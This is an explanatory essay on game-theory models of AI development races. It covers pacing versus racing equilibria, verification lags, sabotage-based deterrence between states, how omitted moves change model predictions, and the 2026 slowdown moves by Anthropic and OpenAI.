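A firm's profits grow at the rate α when it races and shrink at the rate β when its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if both race. Firms discount future profits at the rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, or pairs of strategies. In the racing profile, both firms always race. In the pacing profile, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile, in which case they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader chooses how far to go before pausing to let the other draw level, and may never pause.

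The case for pacing is easiest to see with two level firms on the threshold and a hazard that has the same value, λ, everywhere above it. If the firms pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without danger. Per unit of present profit, all their future profits are worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If they race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the chance of losing everything acts like extra discounting. Racing is worth

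1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ].

Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profits that each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to *g*. If the hazard is lower than this, either firm can do better by racing than by pacing, even if its rival races in response.

A leader on the threshold has to give up more if its rival never slows. It can avoid the hazard for a while by advancing at *g* until the rival catches up, but it loses (1 − *g*)α in growth and gains nothing from the rival, which keeps racing. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

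These two limits divide the possibilities into three regions. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Hazard | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, while permanent pacing from a level start on the threshold is not |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both the racing profile and the pacing profile |
| Above 1 | The pacing profile, while the racing profile is not |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

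The middle region resembles a Stag Hunt, since both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448. A leader that wrongly expects the rival to slow down too therefore loses only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the best reply to this rival.

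The pacing profile doesn't guarantee safety in the high-hazard region. Firms race under this profile if they start far enough above the threshold, so two firms that have already gone far beyond what safety research can handle may keep going.

Faster safety research favours pacing, because firms lose less by matching its speed. More patient firms also find pacing more attractive when the hazard grows with distance, because they give more weight to the greater dangers late in a race. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

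So far the firms' strategies have depended only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let strategies depend on past behaviour, and allow for more general kinds of profit. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α and the firms start level on the threshold, permanent pacing is an equilibrium if and only if each firm values it at least as highly as joint racing at every capability level along the way. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and any departure starts a race that never ends. The threat of a race is credible because racing is a best reply to racing when the hazard stays within that bound.

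Remembering the past doesn't always make firms safer, because they cooperate for profit and the safest arrangement is not always the most profitable. In some cases with fairly patient firms, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

A few of the assumptions favour pacing. For example, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their present systems are. Two firms that put the threshold in different places could each see the other as breaking the agreement. The assumption that a disaster costs the firms only their profits favours racing, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

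### Hidden progress and verification

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not learn of a burst of development until later. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger or become visible to the other firm.

A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race until its rival notices. By then, its lead equals the detection lag multiplied by 1 − *g*, and the rival can't undo that lead by racing. If the hazard is too low for pacing to beat racing, pacing can't be sustained, however short the lag. Pacing can be sustained with any lag when the hazard is high. Between these cases, there is a maximum lag beyond which a firm gains by cheating.

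With the values in the last table (*r* = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6), the maximum lag is about 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.8, it is about 0.35. The units are arbitrary, but firms can tolerate much more secrecy when they think racing is more dangerous. Joint racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, follow their work from inside the company.

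RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a less hopeful result about verification. In its model, two rival states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying, so restraint depends on whichever state finds transparency more burdensome.

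The states in the RAND model also face a deadline, because the arrival of AGI ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a firm that discovers cheating always has time to respond. In the RAND model, the threat of punishment weakens as the states come to believe that AGI is near, so an agreement may fail just when a breach would be most dangerous. The RAND paper recommends arranging in advance for a state's position after AGI to depend on its conduct before it. Fear of catastrophe should still deter some cheating, according to the paper, because a state that cheats shares the risk it creates.

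### Arguments that danger will not stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a bigger shared catastrophe does not make developers more cautious. In this model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster at either developer ruins both. A developer that waits is as exposed to its rival's disaster as it would be to its own. The loss from a disaster is therefore the same whether it deploys or waits, so the size of that loss does not affect its choice.

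A worse possible disaster then lowers the expected value of deploying but doesn't change what the developers do. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which they deploy even though the expected value is negative. This region grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

The tables above contain the same cancellation. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, *c* drops out when the rival accelerates, and in the August post, −*qD* appears in both payoffs against a rival that builds. But a pause is an equilibrium in those games because the cost does not cancel against a rival that holds back. Tan excludes that case by assuming that the race is already under way and that rivals accelerate by default. Tan's result explains why a race may be hard to stop, but it is much weaker evidence that two developers would keep racing if they could see each other slowing down.

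The cancellation also occurs only if the second developer's choice doesn't change the total danger. If two hasty projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, holding back reduces the risk even when the rival doesn't. Tan proposes making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. No court would be left to enforce liability after human extinction. Tan accepts that limit but argues that liability rules would still discourage deployments that could end in either a survivable accident or extinction.

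*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, gives the United States and China the option of sabotage, which the other models leave out. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

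Gan asks how much of the labs' hurry comes from wanting to be first. In Gan's model, each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab can slow almost to a halt, but it can't respond later to what the others do. In the main example, three competing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities and get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen that stretch to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

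These outcomes differ for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap with the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize would then close only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders of removing these causes, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%.

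These percentages rest on assumed inputs rather than measurements of the AI industry. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose this split. The calculation shows how strong the commercial incentive must be to explain a race of that speed, but it can't show that such a race is taking place.

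Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Labs would respond to the greater safety by racing harder, which would offset some of the benefit. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

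One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cut its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals would reduce theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves.

### The case for restraint between the United States and China

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly use game theory to argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Saying this of each state is a strong claim, because it would be false in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

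If the two states play the game only once, the claim requires that each government would rather join a pause than race ahead alone while its rival pauses. In the August post, this means that each government puts the probability of doom at *W*/(*W* + *D*) or higher. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it means that the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone. Repeated play can relax this requirement, because a government may give up a tempting lead if it expects its rival to retaliate, but then governments must be able to detect cheating in time. The argument depends on what the governments in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger, which none of the models can establish.

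Even if both governments fear a catastrophe enough, each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Babic and Wong (2026) also see competition between the two countries as a Stag Hunt, in which the rewards of cooperation include preventing dangerous mistakes. The United States and China took a step toward such cooperation in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. They may prevent some misunderstandings, but neither government could use them to check whether the other had slowed down.

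## What an omitted move is and when it changes the answer

An omitted move is an action that a real player could take but the model leaves out. Every game model of AI development omits moves, because no modeller can list everything that a company or government might do. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced a race model that later papers extend, acknowledges that other strategies are conceivable but includes only three for simplicity. Only some omissions change a model's prediction, and a simple test can identify them if the modeller can estimate the missing move's payoff.

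### Other mistakes that look like omitted moves

Suppose a government shuts down the leading developer, and no race model predicted it. If the laggard lobbied for the shutdown, the modeller omitted one of the laggard's moves. If the government acted for its own reasons, the modeller omitted a player. A missing player is harder to add than a missing move, because the modeller has to decide what the government wants and knows as well as what it can do.

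A model may also list the right move but give it the wrong payoff. This can make a Stag Hunt look like a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the list of moves is complete. Or the model may be wrong about what the players can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose from the same speeds whether or not they can hide their progress, but a long enough delay in detection can make pacing impossible.

Finally, a model may merge two real actions into one move. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets careful developers slow down reckless ones with a single move that covers both reporting a rival to the authorities or the press and refusing to work with it. Merging does no harm if the actions have the same payoffs and provoke the same responses. It would do harm here if a complaint to the authorities led them to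 slow down both developers.

### Testing an added move

Suppose one player in an equilibrium gains an extra move, and everything else in the model stays the same. The player gets *v* in the equilibrium and would get *w* from the new move if the others carried on as before. The equilibrium survives if and only if *w* is no larger than *v*. The other players' strategies are still best replies, because nobody in the old equilibrium uses the new move.

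The extra move may also create new equilibria in which a player uses it. A prediction can then become unreliable even though the old equilibrium survives, because the players could reach one of the new equilibria instead.

A move is strictly dominated if the player has another move that gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Such a move is never a best reply, so no Nash equilibrium includes it, and adding it to a game does not change the set of equilibria. For example, a modeller can leave out a developer's option to delete its own research every evening without changing the equilibria. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) states more generally that, in games with finitely many moves, a modeller can remove strictly dominated moves round after round, including moves that become dominated only after earlier removals, without gaining or losing an equilibrium.

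The result can fail when there are infinitely many moves. In one of Apt's examples, each player names a whole number and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one, so the game has no equilibrium. If a modeller keeps only zero, the remaining game has an equilibrium, because each player has only one move. Leaving out one dominated move is still harmless in such games, but leaving out all of them at once may not be.

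Omitting a weakly dominated move, one that never does better than some other move and sometimes does worse, can also change a game's equilibria. Apt illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise, because the loser always wants to switch. Apt then lets each player stand the coin on its edge, and both lose if either does so. Neither player ever does better by choosing the edge. But if both choose it, neither can gain by switching alone, so the game now has an equilibrium in which both lose.

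The 2021 critic was right that one omission can change a model's answer, but wrong if they meant that any omission might. The test is hard to apply in practice because it requires an estimate of *w*, which nobody can supply for a move that no player has thought of.

### A laggard with another way to stop the leader

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a laggard can affect the leader only by competing with it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the laggard loses and gets half of that, or 0.2. Suppose the laggard can instead ask a court or a government to stop the leader, and that asking is worth *k* to the laggard whatever the leader's safety level. Suppose also that the attempt sometimes fails, in which case the leader has no competitor and can take full precautions.

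If *k* is 0.1, the old equilibrium survives because the laggard prefers the 0.2 it gets by racing. No new equilibrium appears either. If the laggard took the outside action, the leader's best reply would be full precautions, and the laggard could then win the race by switching to a safety level just under 0.8.

If *k* is 0.3, the laggard prefers the outside action to the 0.2 it gets by racing, so the predicted equilibrium no longer holds. No other pair of definite choices is an equilibrium either. When the laggard takes the outside action, the leader takes full precautions, which makes racing attractive to the laggard again. The two then undercut each other until racing is worth less than 0.3 to the laggard, and it goes back to the outside action. The original model gave a 60% chance of disaster, but with the outside action added it no longer gives a definite forecast.

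The value at which the prediction breaks is the laggard's equilibrium payoff, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level. With the lead still at 0.2, it falls quickly as enmity rises:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Prediction fails if the outside action is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The forecast is least reliable when the predicted race is most dangerous, because a laggard that expects to get almost nothing from racing will try almost any other move, including ones the model omits.

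The leader has reason to look for other moves too. It gets only 0.4 in the original equilibrium, but with no rival it could take full precautions and get 1, so buying out the laggard or otherwise removing it is worth up to 0.6 to the leader. If removing the rival did no harm in itself, the chance of disaster would then fall from 60% to zero. A race model that omits a move can therefore overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it.

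### Adding a conditional pause

With a 20% probability of doom, the August 2026 game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides build superintelligence. Suppose each side can also choose a conditional pause, where it pauses as long as its rival does and starts building the moment its rival starts. If both sides choose this move, both pause. The table shows one side's payoffs if each can verify the other's behaviour immediately and without error.

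| This side | Rival pauses | Rival builds | Rival pauses conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pauses** | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Builds** | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| **Pauses conditionally** | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Joint building is still an equilibrium, because a conditional pause against a rival that builds gives −2, no better than building. But joint conditional pausing is now an equilibrium too. A side that switches to building gets −2 instead of 0, because the rival responds at once.

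This arrangement requires much less trust than a Stag Hunt, because a side that pauses conditionally does no worse against a builder than if it had built from the start. The only reason to build is the hope that the rival will pause unconditionally. But the rival has no reason to do that, because a conditional pause gives it at least as high a payoff whatever the other side does, and avoids the −10. If both sides reason this way, they will both pause conditionally.

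The result depends on quick verification. Let *t* measure how late the response comes, from 0 (at once) to 1 (never), and suppose the payoffs change linearly with *t*. A side that builds against a conditional pauser then gets −2 + 8*t*, and the pauser gets −2 − 8*t*. Joint conditional pausing is an equilibrium only if the builder gets no more than 0, so *t* can be at most one quarter.

Trust matters again even below that limit, because a side that responds late does worse than one that never paused. If a side thinks its rival will either build or pause conditionally, it does better by pausing conditionally only if the probability that the rival does the same is above 4*t*. When *t* is 0.1, the side has to be more than 40% sure. A short delay therefore turns the game back into a Stag Hunt, and a longer one into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

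Unreliable verification has a similar effect. Building gives 6 if inspectors miss the violation and −2 if they catch it, so cheating is better than pausing once inspectors miss more than one violation in four. False alarms make this worse, because each one ends a pause that both sides were keeping. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the joint pause is worth −0.4 instead of 0, and the threshold falls to one violation in five. If the sides cannot observe each other at all, neither has the conditional pause as a move. People disagree about whether AI companies would honour such a pause.

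Other bargains that seem just as sensible can fail. In Stafford and Trager's model, where a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that stays out of the race, paying the laggard in money instead may not work. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to resume the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat, so the leader has a reason to honour the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly, though when the reward for coming first is high, the gap between the two must be neither too small nor too large. Leaving technology sharing out of a model of such a race would therefore miss a way to avoid the race, while leaving out cash payments might not change the answer.

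### An option that nobody uses

Modellers can't always ignore a move that nobody is going to make. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) proved this in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, using games in which a player can destroy some of its own payoff, or "burn money".

Suppose two developers, A and B, both gain from following the same safety standard, but each prefers its own. If both follow A's standard, A gets 5 and B gets 1. If both follow B's, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose different standards, both get 0. Agreeing on either standard is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

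Now let A publicly burn 2 units before the two choose. Ben-Porath and Dekel's reasoning goes as follows:

1. If A burns 2 and then follows B's standard, it gets −1 at best. It could have got at least 0 by following B's standard without burning anything.
2. If B sees A burn 2, it should therefore conclude that A will follow its own standard. B's best reply is to follow A's standard too, so A gets 5 − 2 = 3.
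3. A can therefore secure 3 by burning. If A burns nothing, it must be expecting more than 3, and it can get that only under its own standard.
4. B should therefore follow A's standard even if A burns nothing.

A gets its favourite outcome without burning anything, just because it had the option to burn. Checking for Nash equilibria does not reveal this change. If B is determined to follow its own standard, burning only makes A worse off, so agreement on B's standard is still a Nash equilibrium. Ben-Porath and Dekel rule that outcome out with a stronger procedure, in which the players keep discarding weakly dominated plans and each expects the other to do the same. Van Damme had already suggested a similar example in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction*. He concluded that accepting the demanding idea of equilibrium he was examining might require essential changes to much of game theory.

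The same reasoning applies to some Stag Hunts. If only one player can burn small amounts, joint cooperation is the only outcome that survives the procedure. But in Ben-Porath and Dekel's example where both players can burn at the same time, they may both burn and still fail to cooperate. If A and B can instead take turns burning before they choose a standard, whoever burns last gets the standard it prefers. So the prediction depends on who has a useless-looking option and when they can use it.

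None of the race models lets AI companies waste money in public, though they have many ways to do so. This omission probably matters less than the example suggests, because most companies could answer one costly gesture with another, and the argument works only if B draws a rather elaborate conclusion from something A did not do. But an unused move can also decide the outcome in more ordinary cases. For example, a conditional pause would collapse without the threat to build, even though neither side carries out that threat when the pause succeeds.

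### Staying out of the game

Hauert and colleagues (2002) showed that an option to stay out can turn universal defection into a cycle. In a small version, two developers play the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing between Safe and Unsafe, but either can also leave for a quieter business, in which case both get 2.

Joint recklessness fails the test because a developer who leaves gets 2 instead of 1. In every equilibrium of the enlarged game, at least one developer leaves. The cycle appears if many developers meet in pairs, copy whichever behaviour is doing best, and only rarely try new ones. When everyone is reckless, a developer who leaves does better, and others copy it. Once almost everyone has left, a few careful developers can spread, because two of them get 3 each when they meet. A reckless developer can then get 4 by exploiting a careful one, so recklessness takes over again.

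Adding one option replaced a fixed prediction with one that keeps changing. The example works only because leaving protects a developer from its rival, which is not generally true in AI races. In the August 2026 game, a side that withdraws while its rival builds still gets −10, because it loses the race and shares in any disaster. Staying out is then the same as the existing move "pause", so adding it doesn't change the prediction.

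### Adding punishments and promises

Han and various co-authors have added moves to a single AI race model one at a time, so it is easier to see what each one does. In the basic version, each of two developers either takes precautions in every round or never does. A developer that ignores precautions works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. The disaster doesn't hurt its rival, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

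When both developers behave alike, they share the prize. Two careful developers do better than two reckless ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* above 33% when *s* is 1.5. But a reckless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival. From meeting one rival of each kind, a reckless developer gets one and a half prizes, before multiplying by *s*(1 − *p*), and a careful one gets half a prize. Carefulness therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* above 78% for the same *s*. Between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though developers would be better off if all were careful.

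A conditional strategy helped in the August 2026 game, but it made no difference when Han and colleagues let some developers start carefully and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. The prize in their model is much larger than the earnings along the way. A reckless rival gets ahead in the first round, and by the time the other developer responds, it can no longer catch up. This is an extreme form of the slow verification problem, because even a one-round delay is too long.

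Punishment has more effect. Han and colleagues add careful developers who give up some of their own speed to slow down a reckless rival. In part of the range between 33% and 78%, this produces another cycle. Punishers displace reckless developers, but with nobody left to punish, they do no better than careful developers who never punish. The number of punishers can then fall by chance, and reckless developers return. If a punisher can bring both developers to a complete stop, punishers have the advantage over reckless developers throughout the range. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses fast development when *p* is below 33%, where the developers as a group would do better by taking the risk.

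Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, address this drawback by adding a promise. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that breaks its promise may face punishment, but one that openly refuses to promise does not. They compare five strategies:

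| Strategy | Promises? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Careful promiser | Yes | Takes precautions if the rival promises too, but never punishes |
| Punishing promiser | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a rival that breaks its promise |
| Cheat | Yes | Ignores precautions anyway |
| Open risk-taker | No | Ignores precautions |
| Careful non-promiser | No | Always takes precautions |

When *p* is low, open risk-takers dominate, and nobody punishes them. At intermediate values, developers who make promises and punish cheats dominate. They ignore precautions whenever a rival refuses to promise, so a reckless developer can't exploit them by refusing. When *p* is high, careful developers who make no promises dominate. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes instead, although small penalties work less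 well at intermediate values of *p*.

Adding the option to decline a promise therefore changes the policy advice. Without that option, punishing all recklessness can be harmful when the risk is low, but once developers can decline, a regulator can punish only broken promises and doesn't have to know how high the risk is. This advice depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If the public or the other developers suffer too, a developer that takes risks openly should not escape punishment just because it was honest. Stafford and Trager criticise the basic model on this point, and also because it describes a kind of natural selection among developers instead of their strategic choices. The second objection matters because Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that copy one another, while the race to build the most advanced AI involves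 only a few companies and governments, which can plan ahead.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Han and colleagues mention that a developer might attack a rival's computers to gain an advantage, but they model only interventions by careful developers against reckless ones. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make sabotage central to their proposal for preventing a race between great powers. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

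They argue that a state cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds. They can start with spying and escalate through secret tampering and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. A state that foresees this won't try to build superintelligence alone.

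Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. A data centre above ground cannot withstand a hypersonic missile. Burying the data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because states would ignore a treaty that nobody could verify or enforce. States could use sabotage to enforce a treaty, and the threat of it would give them a reason to accept inspections.

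The payoffs from the August 2026 game help show when such a threat is believable. Suppose one side builds while the other pauses, and the pausing side can sabotage the project with a 90% chance of success. It gets 0 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, an average of −1 before any retaliation. If its only alternative is to accept defeat, which gives −10, sabotage is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from retaliation is below 9. If it could join the race instead and get −2, that loss has to be below 1. So a threat of sabotage is much more believable from a state that can't compete than from one that can.

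Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes a similar point in an assessment of the proposal. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) China might not bother to attack American AI projects if it expects to follow closely behind them, while Russia may have more reason to do so because it has less hope of competing. Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a personal probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

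| Claim | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Even a superintelligence may struggle to overcome China's nuclear deterrent |
| China will then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China may fear retaliation, and there is no clear point at which to act |
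| The United States will back down instead of risking a world war | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or move development to protected sites |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence will work as described. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but the calculation shows how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is fairly likely. The claim that MAIM is already the default looks overconfident by comparison.

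Perhaps the most serious weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that AI development provides no clear trigger for an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, and a state could enlarge one in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney answers that ambiguity can also deter, since a state that doesn't know the limit may stay well below it. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage to show its limits and leave time to negotiate.

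*Against racing to AGI* objects that the threat of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues treat missile strikes as a last resort, but if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and tampering, missiles may be the only threat left. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says a regime of this kind may arise by default, but that it can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China, Russia and the United States could.

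Adding sabotage also changes the advice on espionage that began the 2021 dispute. GAA advised discouraging spying between AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say spying helps make deterrence more stable, since a state can't threaten a project that it doesn't know about. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can keep watch and have less need for missiles. Spying might still breed enmity between rivals that can sabotage each other, which was GAA's concern. But anyone who uses a race model to argue for secrecy has to explain why the players in it can't attack each other.

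## Moves AI developers have made, checked against the models

During 2026 the leading AI companies delayed training, held back finished models, let outsiders watch them work, asked for laws restricting them and urged one another to slow down. Most race models leave out several of these moves. The delays are also a rough test of the claim that developers will always race, although a company can slow down for reasons that have little to do with its rivals.

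### What the developers did

Anthropic and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made most of the moves that matter for the models:

- In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the change as a sign of how competition weakens safety rules.
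- From February to June 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos. Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article.
- In June, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had also promised to slow down if every rival did the same, Tech Trenches reports.
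- In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. It spent the time on security and safety tests. According to Rodriguez, the testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.
- On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Amodei also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.
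- The four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
- Later in September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that Gan analysed with a race model.
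- On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
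- A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### Which of these moves the models contain

In the table below, "yes" means players in the model can choose the move. "Setting" means they can't, but a modeller could represent its effects by changing a payoff or some other fixed part of the model. "No" means the model can't represent the move in either way.

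| Real move | Armstrong and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a finished model | No | Yes | No | No | Setting |
| Move staff from capabilities to safety | Yes | Setting | Yes | Setting | Setting |
| Relax safeguards after a rival does | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
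| Admit outside evaluators | Setting | No | No | No | Setting |
| Support regulation | Setting | Setting | Setting | Setting | Setting |
| Urge rivals in public to slow down | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. A team in Armstrong's model can't stop, but the entry is a yes because a delay spent on safety has the same effect as a higher safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, so a firm that moved a hundred researchers to safety work would gain nothing from the move unless the modeller raised that rate. This omission matters because, according to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work and is moving more than 100 other employees.

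The row on regulation makes the models look more complete than they are. Any of them can include a law that punishes recklessness, because the modeller only has to lower the payoff from racing. But companies also try to shape the law, and they want different things. According to an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, because they thought it would entrench the top three AI companies. One of the callers, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later. Changing a payoff for everyone can't show which companies would get the law they want, or whether a company would do better by lobbying than by racing under the present rules.

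None of the models lets a developer talk to its rivals. In a Prisoner's Dilemma this omission is harmless, because racing is the best reply whatever the rival promises. In a Stag Hunt, talk could matter, since each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. But the September endorsements were weak grounds for trust. Sinha points out that they named no rate of progress and required no sacrifice. A developer that meant to keep racing would also have had a reason to make them, because in the August 2026 game even a side that builds does better if its rival pauses.

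### Were the pauses costly?

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to explain with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the only moves are to build or to pause, because pausing is never a best reply in that game. Armstrong's 2013 model, in which a leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, fits them better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If so, a leader a few months ahead spent six weeks on safety, which is roughly what Armstrong's model predicts.

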